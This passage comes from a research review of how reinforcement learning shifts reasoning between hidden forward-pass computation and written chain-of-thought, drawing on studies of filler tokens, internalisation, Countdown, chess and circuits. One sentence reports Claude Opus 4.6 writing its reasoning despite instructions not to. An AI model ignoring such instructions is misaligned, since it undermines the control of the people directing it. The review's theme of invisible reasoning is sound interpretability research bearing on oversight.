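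- They multiplied the weight change from training by a constant, without training further. At three times its size, the 8B model reached 72%, just under the 74% it had originally scored with thinking on, and no multiple they tried went higher. In 51% of its answers it also wrote the marker that closes a reasoning block, although no block was open. The original model had not done so once in 1,260 thinking-off answers.
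- In each layer's activations, they found eight directions that separate thinking on from thinking off. While the trained model wrote, they kept resetting its activations along those directions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, which removes 75% of the gain over the original model's 18.9% in this experiment. The average answer shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Swapping the other way gave the original model half the gain. Eight directions of high variance removed only 22%, and eight random ones removed nothing.
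- They looked for attention heads that read the empty reasoning block. When they blocked that reading in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original 8B model shifted by 0.78 towards thinking on, against 0.03 for random heads. One of these heads, copied from the trained model into the original, produced 44% of the shift that training causes.

The reward brings thinking back even though it does not depend on style. Among the original model's answers to the same question, the correct ones resembled its thinking-on text slightly more than the wrong ones did, so reinforcing the correct ones also reinforces that style. A single gradient step moved the activations by 0.0075 in the thinking-on direction, and the movement disappeared when Zhu and colleagues shuffled which answers got credit.

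Some of the gain may have another source. The original model scored 29% when steered to use about as many reflective expressions as the trained model, which scored 43%. That gap would fit the trained model having also learned to take better steps, but it is only suggestive, because the 29% rests on one attempt at each of 90 problems. The starting models had also already been through reasoning training, so the experiment can't show how their thinking behaviour first arose.

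All the 8B scores come from answers that averaged at least 2,700 tokens, so none of these conditions involves a direct answer, and both the 17% and the 43% belong with the written-reasoning scores. A rise in thinking-off accuracy is therefore very little evidence of what a model can do in one forward pass.

### From 42.0% to 66.5% on four-digit products

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, with a reward for the exact product. Before its answer, the model could write only filler tokens, such as lists of colours or random numbers. They report that its accuracy without filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%.

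That looks like a gain of 24.5 points in single-pass arithmetic. But both figures come from prompts with no examples, and the paper gives several other baselines without filler:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training, no examples | 42.0% (57.3% in another experiment) |
| Before training, ten examples | about 70% in the main comparison |
| After training, no examples | 66.5% |
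| After training, number of examples not stated | 73.2% |

Each example is a multiplication problem followed by its product. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to multiply, yet they raised the untrained model's accuracy above what training achieved without them. Most of the 24.5 points probably come from getting the model to use an ability it already had. If the 73.2% also comes from prompts with ten examples, training improved the arithmetic itself by three or four points. Baherwani and colleagues also report that training raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts but hardly raised the accuracy of a single attempt.

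Direct-answer scores depend on the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B got none of the four-digit products right without examples and 90.6% with ten. Through a commercial service it got 99.3%. When Sin and colleagues told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it, Llama-3.3-70B's score on one level of the AMC competition rose from 19.8% to 28.7%. No reasoning came before the answer in either case, so the instruction alone changed what the pass computed. A careless prompt can therefore lead to an underestimate of D₀ or D₁, as it can for W₀.

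### Comparisons with reasoning training

The closest thing to a comparison of direct answers before and after reasoning training comes from two Moonshot AI models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested Kimi K2, which they describe as not trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and its successor K2.5, which was. One task was to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The other was to solve a short chain of equations. Without written steps, K2 answered 27% of the addition problems and 18% of the equation problems correctly, while K2.5 answered 39% and 31%.

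So direct answers did not get worse, which counts against replacement on these tasks. But other differences between the models could have affected the scores. K2.5's training also differed from K2's in other ways, including the use of images, and K2 was run in a compressed 4-bit version on the fact task.

A controlled study has the opposite gap. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. They ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once with written reasoning and once with a demand for the answer alone. They also trained a model to imitate correct answers, again with no reasoning. These are the scores on OpenToM, a set of questions about short stories:

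| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning, answer only | Imitation, answer only | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.6% | 60.1% | 77.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 78.7% | 83.1% | 89.1% |

The 7B model scored about ten points higher with written reasoning, but more than half of that gain comes from one of the seven question types, which asks about a character's attitude. On these questions, the answer-only model scored 36%, no better than before training, and the reasoning model scored 76%. After imitation training, the same 7B model scored 65% with no written steps. It could therefore do much better on these questions in a single pass than answer-only reinforcement learning had taught it to. Reasoning seems to help here partly by making the task easier to learn.

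Zhong and colleagues also removed the final answer from the trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the untrained 7B model. This raised the untrained model's accuracy from 46.4% to 74.7%, about two-thirds of the gain from training. The text evidently contains much of what the trained model learned, although some of it may still give the answer away. On a different dataset, which models can solve with simple tricks, the answer-only model scored slightly higher than the reasoning model, 96.1% to 94.3%. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* similarly reports that training without reasoning works about as well on tasks where the reasoning text has become empty.

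What Zhong and colleagues' comparison lacks is a direct-answer score for the model they trained to reason. The answer-only model can't stand in for it, because it had different training. Here are the cells that the other studies fill, in per cent:

| Model and task | D₀ | W₀ | D₁ | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, AIME | – | 15.6 | – | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-8B trained with thinking off, AIME | – | 17 | – | 43 |
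| Qwen3-235B trained without steps, four-digit products | 42.0 | – | 66.5 | – |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5, adding two facts | 27 | – | 39 | – |

No row is complete, so we can't calculate how much reasoning training widened the gap between written and direct answers. The missing measurements would take little compute. For example, one could test Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the reasoning model trained from it, on the same problems, with ten question-and-answer examples in the prompt and no room to write out steps.

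Two further studies suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model rely more on its written reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model learned to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, rewarded only for its answer. After a few updates, it stopped writing steps and gave terse answers. The answers became more consistent, but the model did poorly when it had to name the exact sequence, so it had probably learned a shortcut. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) studies models that rate image quality. Reinforcement learning improved both their written reasoning and how they used it with the image to produce a score, and the trained models could depend less on the text than their base models did.

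### Filler tokens in recent models

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a row of dots and found no benefit over answering directly. Recent models often benefit from such filler. Brauer and colleagues describe tests by Ryan Greenblatt on models including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, none of them trained specifically to use filler. On questions that require three facts in succession, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

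Baherwani and colleagues tested whether counting from 1 to 100 improved the accuracy of 13 models. With counting, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but did not improve on nested arithmetic, and GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either. The largest reported gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, is unreliable because the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases despite instructions not to, and discarding those answers probably left mostly easy problems.

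Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to check whether the models work on a problem while processing filler, which a higher score with filler doesn't prove. With the logit lens, they found the first fact in an addition problem near the start of the filler, the second fact later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not. They also replaced the stored activations at the filler positions with those from another problem. In a task with one fact and one given number, the model then gave the other problem's answer in 13% of cases. That answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs.

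In other cases, filler tokens help for reasons unrelated to the problem. Without examples in the prompt, adding counting tokens as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, the score was still 60.7%, so the gain didn't come from arithmetic on the two numbers at those positions.

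Filler adds positions without adding serial depth, so it should help mainly with work that a model can do in parallel. In one test consistent with this, Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised its success on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%. A product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit, so the model can check this without multiplying. Filler made no significant difference to its success on a harder rule about remainders after division by three.

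Reinforcement learning did not strengthen the effect of filler. After training on multiplication, Qwen3-235B scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler. Fine-tuning it on filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5 did not strengthen the effect either. The model learned to reproduce the sequences, but any gain in accuracy also appeared without them.

### The same steps inside a pass and in the text

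The chain of equations shows how one model distributes the same steps with and without written reasoning. In one of Brauer and colleagues' examples, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164.

When DeepSeek V3 answered such problems directly, the operands appeared in earlier layers at the answer position and the answer appeared in later ones. With 25 dots, the values spread out over the dots in the same order. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

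This comes close to relocation in the strict sense, but the change comes from the prompt, not from retraining the model. The model also often fails to complete the steps inside the forward pass. It solved 31% of these problems when answering directly and up to 61% with filler.

### Two facts in one pass

Models show a similar weakness on questions that chain facts together. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models often fail a two-step question even though they can answer each step separately. They may retrieve the intermediate fact correctly but then not use it in the higher layers.

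Another of Brauer and colleagues' questions asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The model has to identify the capital, Chandigarh, and then its last letter, h. If it identifies Chandigarh only at layer 40, and the layers that handle spelling come earlier, it can't use them in the same pass. Biran and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on other two-step questions by copying activations from late layers back into earlier ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing "Chandigarh" as a token would have a similar effect, since the next pass processes the name from the first layer.

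DeepSeek V3 got 61% of such two-step recall questions right when answering directly, and Kimi K2 got 69%. With filler, their scores rose to 70% and 75%. Large models can therefore often do two-step recall in a single pass. According to Brauer and colleagues, neither model had been trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

### Scale, data and memorisation

If single passes have improved from one generation of models to the next, reasoning training is only one possible cause, since newer models are often also larger and trained on more text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much scale this kind of ability needs. It tests models trained from scratch on a puzzle that gives the birth years of three people, pairs three newcomers with them by year of birth, and asks when one of the newcomers was born. Even models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training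 text did not reliably beat guessing. The much larger DeepSeek V3 can chain two facts, which suggests that size and data contribute a good deal, although the puzzle supplies its facts in the prompt and the Haryana question relies on memory.

Size alone doesn't ensure good direct answers. Qwen3 480B, which is comparable in scale to DeepSeek V3, got only 43% on the letter questions. Reasoning training doesn't reliably go with good direct answers either. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 Maverick, which has no reasoning mode, multiplied four-digit numbers directly with 77.0% accuracy, while the reasoning model GLM-5 was 42.2% accurate. They warn against using the figures to rank models because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. Still, differences this large make it hard to attribute better single-pass accuracy to any one kind of training.

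Memorisation is a harder alternative explanation to rule out, since a model that has seen an answer doesn't need to compute it. It can't explain much of the multiplication, because the test problems are random and there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A model may well have memorised the small products it uses, but it still has to combine them. Memorisation is a greater risk with facts, because a web page may state the combined fact directly. But few pages are likely to add the atomic number of tungsten to that of carbon, and both numbers appear in DeepSeek V3's activations, which is further evidence that the model looks them up and adds them.

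### Training written steps back into the pass

Implicit chain of thought trains a model to carry out reasoning steps in its forward passes instead of writing them down. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, proposed a simple method for this called stepwise internalisation. A model first learns to write all its steps. Training then removes the step tokens a few at a time until none are left and the model has to go straight from the question to the answer.

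In one example, a model learns to multiply 12 × 34, with the digits in reverse order so that the units come first. It initially writes the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. These steps take up six tokens, and training removes one token per stage. By stage six the model answers 408 directly. Its input and output are then the same as those of a model trained without steps from the beginning, but it was trained to write the steps in earlier stages.

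That difference can decide whether the model learns the task at all. *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, gives multiplication as an example. Baherwani and colleagues report that the 2024 method also reached over 50% on GSM8K with no visible reasoning. None of the ten open models that Sin and colleagues tested two years later scored as high when answering directly. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since those models hadn't been trained in this way to do so.

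Deng, Choi and Shieber distinguish between using written steps to help a model learn during training and using them as a scratchpad when it answers. Stepwise internalisation keeps only the first use. The attitude questions in Zhong and colleagues' study can be read the same way, since a single pass could answer many of them, but the model had not learned to do so through reinforcement learning without the text.

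Training on text that comes after the answer also seems to help a little. Sin and colleagues trained models on justifications the models wrote after their answers, without any training signal on the answers themselves. Direct answers improved in 91% of model-benchmark combinations, though the relative improvement on GSM8K was less than 3%.

For at least some tasks, computation that has moved into written reasoning can therefore be moved back into the forward pass. If a reasoning model has come to write down partial products that it could once handle internally, further training might get it to handle them internally again.

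Internalisation is limited because the steps have to fit into a fixed number of layers. The six tokens of 12 × 34 fit, but a long chain of dependent steps may not. The successes so far involve school arithmetic and word problems with short solutions. *Learning through Internalization* leaves open the question of which tasks are easy to internalise and which are hard.

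## Controlled training: new steps or new sequences of old steps

When a reasoning model solves a problem that its base model failed, outsiders rarely know which steps of the solution the base model could already do, because they don't know everything in its training text. With synthetic tasks, the experimenter generates the problems, knows which steps each one needs, and can train a model on some combinations of steps and test it on others. If reinforcement learning teaches new steps, the forward passes must compute something they didn't compute before. If it teaches only new sequences of old steps, the passes can perform much the same computations on new inputs, as the addition view says.

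### Planning inside the layers

Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2024, involves no reinforcement learning, but it gives the clearest small-scale picture of a step that could move into the text. Ye, Xu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented school word problems. The models were built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, most of them with 12 layers. Each problem defines several quantities in terms of one another, in random order, and asks for one of them. All sums keep only the remainder after division by 23, so the numbers stay small. One problem gives 17 school daypacks in each dance studio and 13 messenger backpacks in each film studio, and asks how many backpacks Central High has. In outline, the written solution goes:

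- film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 30, which leaves 7
- school daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 32, which leaves 9
- backpacks in each film studio: 9 + 13 = 22
- backpacks at Central High: 7 × 22 = 154, which leaves 16

The problem also describes a second school, which the solution leaves out. The training solutions contained only necessary steps, and on similar test problems the models almost never computed anything unnecessary. To leave out the second school, a model has to work backwards from the question to find what the answer depends on. It writes down the calculations but not this planning, so the planning happens in the forward passes.

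To check this, Ye and colleagues froze the model, stopped it just before the solution, and trained a probe to tell from its activations whether the answer depended on a given quantity. The probe was more than 99% accurate on problems like those in training. On problems with an unusual choice of question, the models sometimes wrote unneeded steps. The probe was right about those quantities less than half the time, so it usually made the same mistake as the model. This suggests the model uses the plan the probe detects, although the evidence is only a correlation.

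Longer plans needed more layers. On the longest problems, which took 32 operations, a model with four wide layers got 27% right, while one with 20 narrow layers and about half as many parameters got 87%. No training problem had taken more than 21 operations. Within a 20-layer model, the lower layers identified quantities close to the question, but only higher layers reliably identified those several links further back. The model seems to trace the dependencies back from the question as it moves up through its layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and didn't find it, so a model trained on a single task may use its depth in a way that a general one doesn't.

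Ye and colleagues then remark that a model would no longer need so much depth if the training solutions spelled out the backward reasoning. That would be relocation in the strict sense, because the probes show that the planning initially happens inside the pass. It is also plausible in theory, since once a link is written down, the next pass only has to look up one more. But they inferred this from their results and did not test what happens when a model writes the plan, as they measured only the silent planning and its dependence on depth.

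Writing the plan might not stop the silent planning. The same models worked out which quantities depended on which before they had read the question, even for quantities that the solution never used. If a model trained on written plans still planned silently, the written planning would be adding to the silent planning rather than replacing it. Training a four-layer model on written plans would show whether it catches up, and repeating the probes would show whether the silent planning fades.

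### Building expressions in Countdown

In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to reach a target. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The reward was 0.9 for a correct expression and 0.1 for correct formatting. The four operations are the old steps here, and each solution is one way of combining them.

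A classic puzzle asks for 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. The only solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which looks like this as a tree:

```
      ÷
     / \
    8   −
       / \
      3   ÷
         / \
        8   3
```

The calculation runs from the bottom up: 8 ÷ 3 is 8/3, then 3 − 8/3 is 1/3, and 8 ÷ 1/3 is 24. But the expression runs from left to right, so the model writes "8 ÷ (" before it writes the part that equals 1/3. Park, Kaur and Arora call such trees right-heavy, because three of the four numbers are on the right-hand branch. They also made all patterns about equally common in training, because the usual way of generating puzzles produces A + B + C + D far more often than A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), and rarity alone could have made the second pattern look hard.

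Models learned balanced trees first and had the most trouble with right-heavy ones. The table covers four-number trees with division at the top and gives the share of answers of each shape that were correct:

| Shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (A × B − C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

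Park, Kaur and Arora seem to overstate the difficulty when they call the need to look ahead a fundamental bottleneck. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy trees shrinks from 16 points in the smallest model to three in the largest, and with subtraction at the top, the 7B model does slightly better on right-heavy trees. The difficulty also did not appear when they trained a model to imitate solutions. Perhaps this is because imitation gives the model complete right-heavy solutions, while reinforcement learning can reward them only after the model happens to produce them.

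The models learned combinations they had never practised. In one run, the training puzzles excluded every solution built on A ÷ B + C, but the 1.5B model still learned to use that pattern and its four-number extensions. A 1.5B model trained normally solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts, although it had trained on neither length. The base model could already write the excluded patterns, but it very rarely wrote one for a puzzle that the pattern would solve, even with 512 times as many samples as training used. So reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model when to use a pattern. This agrees with the finding that steering a base model at the right moments recovers part of the gain from reinforcement learning.

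Addition fits these results best, since the model arranges the same operations in new ways. But choosing the right arrangement is also computation, and it may happen inside a forward pass or in the attempts a model writes before its final expression. The study classifies only final expressions, so its results can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

There is some evidence of the same preference outside puzzles. Of the proofs that a 32B theorem-proving model learned to imitate, 35% were right-heavy, compared with 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. The version of the model between imitation and reinforcement learning wasn't available, so imitation may account for part of the drop.

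### Chess models from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied chess models through every stage of training. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them to write several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. They then trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only if every move of the solution was right. The models' reasoning consists entirely of chess moves, so an engine can check each step.

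They asked whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the fine-tuned model's preferences. Under uniform sharpening,

new probability of a move ∝ (old probability)^α, with α > 1

Suppose four moves have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16% and 4%. With α = 2 they become about 68%, 25%, 7% and 0.4%. This uniform sharpening never changes the order of the moves, and it described the trained models only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured more often than on easy ones. It also sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three on hard puzzles, which uniform sharpening can't do.

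The reasoning also changed in the two runs that Shen and colleagues examined closely, with 20 and 50 million parameters. The models proposed better moves for both sides and considered more alternatives, but their longest lines hardly grew, and they still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves. In theory, written steps are most valuable for long chains in which each step depends on the last, but here the models mostly learned through reinforcement learning to use the text to compare more short lines. The fine-tuning may be partly responsible, because it taught the models to imitate continuations sampled from a pretrained model, and those may rarely have contained deep lines worth reinforcing.

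Better proposals suggest that individual forward passes improved, which rearranging old steps alone would not achieve. The improvement may also come from the text, because a model can choose its second line in light of the first. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned some models to give moves without first writing continuations, but they ran reinforcement learning only on models that wrote them. The study therefore can't compare direct answers before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't test for replacement.

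### What pass@k measures

Much of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new ability turns on pass@k. If each of a model's k attempts at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, its chance of solving the problem at least once is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Take a benchmark of two problems, with invented probabilities:

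| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A trained model can be four times as good as its base model on a single attempt, while the base model solves more problems if each gets 100 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues report this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The paper concludes that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) stays within what the base model can already do, whereas distillation can extend it.

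To see how much of this was lucky guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. On similarly hard AIME problems, it had at least one valid chain for five of the six they could judge. They also saw crossings on programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain little of the result.

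The chess study reports correct moves that were nearly absent before reinforcement learning, yet Shen and colleagues found that pass@16 stayed nearly flat for their larger models. Both can be true under the pass@k formula. A move with a probability of 3% turns up at least once in 128 attempts 98% of the time, so by that standard the model could already find it, even though it nearly always fails on a single attempt.

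Longer solutions make the distinction sharper. If a solution needs three such moves in a row, and they are independent, the old model has a 0.003% chance of getting all three per attempt and about a 0.3% chance over 128 attempts, even though it can sometimes make each move. Raising the chance of each move to 50% makes the whole solution succeed one time in eight. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Park, Kaur and Arora consider pass@k too coarse because it scores a whole attempt and doesn't show which parts a model has learned to combine.

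The dispute also has limited bearing on where computation happens, because pass@k compares written reasoning before and after training, over multiple attempts per problem. If Yue and colleagues are right, the model could already write the useful sequences, and training made them more likely. That leaves little need for new steps inside single forward passes, but it doesn't show whether direct answers got better or worse.

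### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues take the opposite view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), arguing that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes that paper's setting as artificial transformations of strings. In an invented example, g doubles each letter and f reverses a string, so g turns "cat" into "ccaatt" and f turns that into "ttaacc". A model that writes down "ccaatt" needs only f in the passes that follow. If it learns to do this, it has gained a new sequence of old steps.

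Other experiments find that models don't automatically learn to combine steps they already know. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of small algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it didn't help at all, even though the model could do the individual parts. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, as *Select and Improve* notes. The results may differ because a reward can reinforce a correct chain only if the model sometimes produces one, and the two starting models may have differed in how often they did.

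Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, set a harder test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills, always separately, and then gave it problems that needed both. It improved strongly on the separate skills, but in almost all cases this did not carry over to the combined problems. One pair consists of finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of

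x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The two polynomials factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common factor is x² + 1. A model can't find it by applying the two skills one after the other. The first polynomial's only real root is 1 and the second's are 2 and −2, so listing the real roots and looking for a match turns up nothing. The model has to extend the idea of a common factor to polynomials, which is arguably a new step. Sun and colleagues also tried problems that look familiar but need a different strategy, and accuracy on most of them stayed near zero after training.

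Xu and colleagues get much better results with a milder kind of combination. They join existing MATH problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. In their example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. These are 5 and 2, so the sum, X, is 7. The second problem contains an unknown Y in place of the number 1, and the text says that Y is 6 less than X. They trained models on chains of two and tested them on chains of three:

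| Model | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains could come from better accuracy on single problems rather than better chaining. If the three parts are independent, the chance of solving a chain is the cube of the chance of solving one part. A rise in single-problem accuracy from 74% to 89% would then be enough to explain the 4B model's rise from 40% to 69% on chains. Late in ordinary training, though, the model solved about 75% of its training problems on every attempt, so its accuracy on single problems was probably above 74% already. That suggests the model was less accurate when it had to chain problems, and that training on chains recovered part of the loss. Some of that recovery may just come from familiarity with the odd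 wording of the joined problems. Scores for the same parts on their own would help separate these explanations.

The control experiments suggest that chained problems help because the model has to carry a result forward. With equal numbers of training prompts, chains of two raised the 4B model's average over six ordinary benchmarks from 28.1% to 30.3%. Pasting two unconnected problems together lowered it to 24.8%, and giving the model the first answer left it at 28.0%. A correct final answer almost always followed a correct intermediate one, and the model got the first part wrong and the last part right in only 0.43% of attempts. Rewarding the final answer therefore also trains the earlier steps on these problems, unlike on the puzzles where the written reasoning became empty.

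Differences in training help explain the contrast with OMEGA. Sun and colleagues never rewarded combined solutions during training, but their test problems require merging skills. Xu and colleagues rewarded combined solutions, then tested on problems with one more link of the same kind. Park, Kaur and Arora would count that as generalising to greater length rather than building a new structure. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

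Written reasoning helps with a chain of problems because the model can write 7 for X and then treat the next problem almost as a fresh one. The gains are therefore what addition predicts. Showing relocation would require evidence that the models once carried X forward inside a pass and stopped doing so, which none of these experiments tested. OMEGA's failures are harder to classify. Writing more steps can't supply an idea that no forward pass produces, so training that enabled models to solve such problems would probably have to change the computation inside the passes.

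### From small tasks to large training runs

Developers of the largest models have far more training problems and compute than these experiments used. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 training problems for each setting, and Park, Kaur and Arora made one pass through their puzzles. A skill that doesn't transfer after so little training might transfer after a thousand times as much. The gap on right-heavy trees shrank in larger models, which shows that a weakness can fade with model size alone.

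The chess study is the only one here that estimates how results change with scale. How well a model predicted human moves after pretraining was an excellent guide to its puzzle accuracy after reinforcement learning, and the same pattern appeared in a 1B language model trained on mathematics. As the total training budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also rose, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. If that trend continued, the balance between strengthening old moves and finding rare ones could shift too. But Shen and colleagues fitted the trend only to models of up to 680 million parameters, so extending it to models a thousand times larger would be a guess.

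These experiments are also more informative than a large training run because the basic steps are known in advance, such as the four operations in Countdown. A frontier model has trained on a large part of the internet, so nobody can list the steps it could do before reinforcement learning. If it then solves a polynomial problem like OMEGA's, it may have combined two skills for the first time, or it may have become better at recalling a textbook method from its earlier training.

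## Circuits at work while a model writes its reasoning

Models trained on chained problems get better at writing down a result and using it later, but their scores don't show how the forward passes do this. The last line of the worked example is 2820 + 376 = 3196. To write it, a model has to find the two partial products in its earlier text and add them. It then has to decide whether to stop or check the sum. Researchers have traced circuits for parts of this process, mostly in small models on narrow tasks.

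### Finding the earlier result

*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how a forward pass finds the information it needs, though it predates reasoning models. The paper studied transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained on tasks that required going through a list one item at a time and updating a running state. In one task, the state was whether the number of 1s so far was odd (1) or even (0), and the models learned to write the state after every item.

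For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct states are 1, 1, 0, 1. The list fills positions 1 to 4, an end marker sits at position 5, and the written states start at position 6. Suppose the model has written two states, so the last token is at position 7. It writes the third state as follows:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward part works out which item comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
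3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and fetches the item there, a 1.
4. The second feed-forward part combines this item with the last written state, also a 1, which is still in the residual stream at position 7. Two 1s make an even number, so the model writes 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. They designed it on paper and then found it in the trained models, where the attention patterns hardly varied with the contents of the list. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked all attention routes except these two, but fell to near chance when they blocked either one.

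The heads only fetch information, so they can serve different tasks. Cabannes and colleagues took a model that had learned to copy lists and retrained only its second feed-forward part on the odd-or-even task. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. If large models have similar heads, reasoning training could teach them new sequences of steps without building a new way to retrieve results, as addition predicts.

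The toy circuit finds items by counting positions, which works because every item has one written state. In a normal solution, 2820 and 376 could appear anywhere, so a model has to find them by their content. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study of Llama 2 that comes closer to this case. As the model reasoned about relationships between categories, attention heads in early layers moved information along the relationships relevant to the current sub-question.

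Even the toy models didn't always learn the same circuit. When the internal vectors were narrower, the second head sometimes attended only to every other item, and a model with a single layer solved the odd-or-even task in an entirely different way. Two models can therefore write the same steps using different circuits.

### Keeping track of the state

In the iteration head, the last written token holds the state. Larger models may also represent the state internally. Pan and colleagues report that *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found feed-forward neurons in later layers that correspond to particular problem states. In the shell game, for example, certain neurons would be active when the ball is under the third cup. The circuit updates the state with each written step and still works when some steps are noisy or missing.

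If the text leaves out one swap, the model has to apply two swaps in a single pass or recover the position of the ball in some other way. A circuit that only copied the last written state could not do this. The text may therefore not be the only record of how far a calculation has got, which could be one reason why some answers stay the same when parts of the reasoning are cut.

### The small sums inside a written solution

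Once the heads have fetched the numbers, the model must calculate with them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how pretrained models do this in a single pass. They gave Llama 3 8B and three other models four-token prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced activations with those from other problems to see which parts of the model affected the answer. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. In Llama 3 8B, feed-forward neurons in the upper half of the network then produce the answer.

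Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. If a second neuron favours numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both, and further rules can favour 158 over the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. It is neither a general procedure, such as column subtraction, nor a memorised table of answers.

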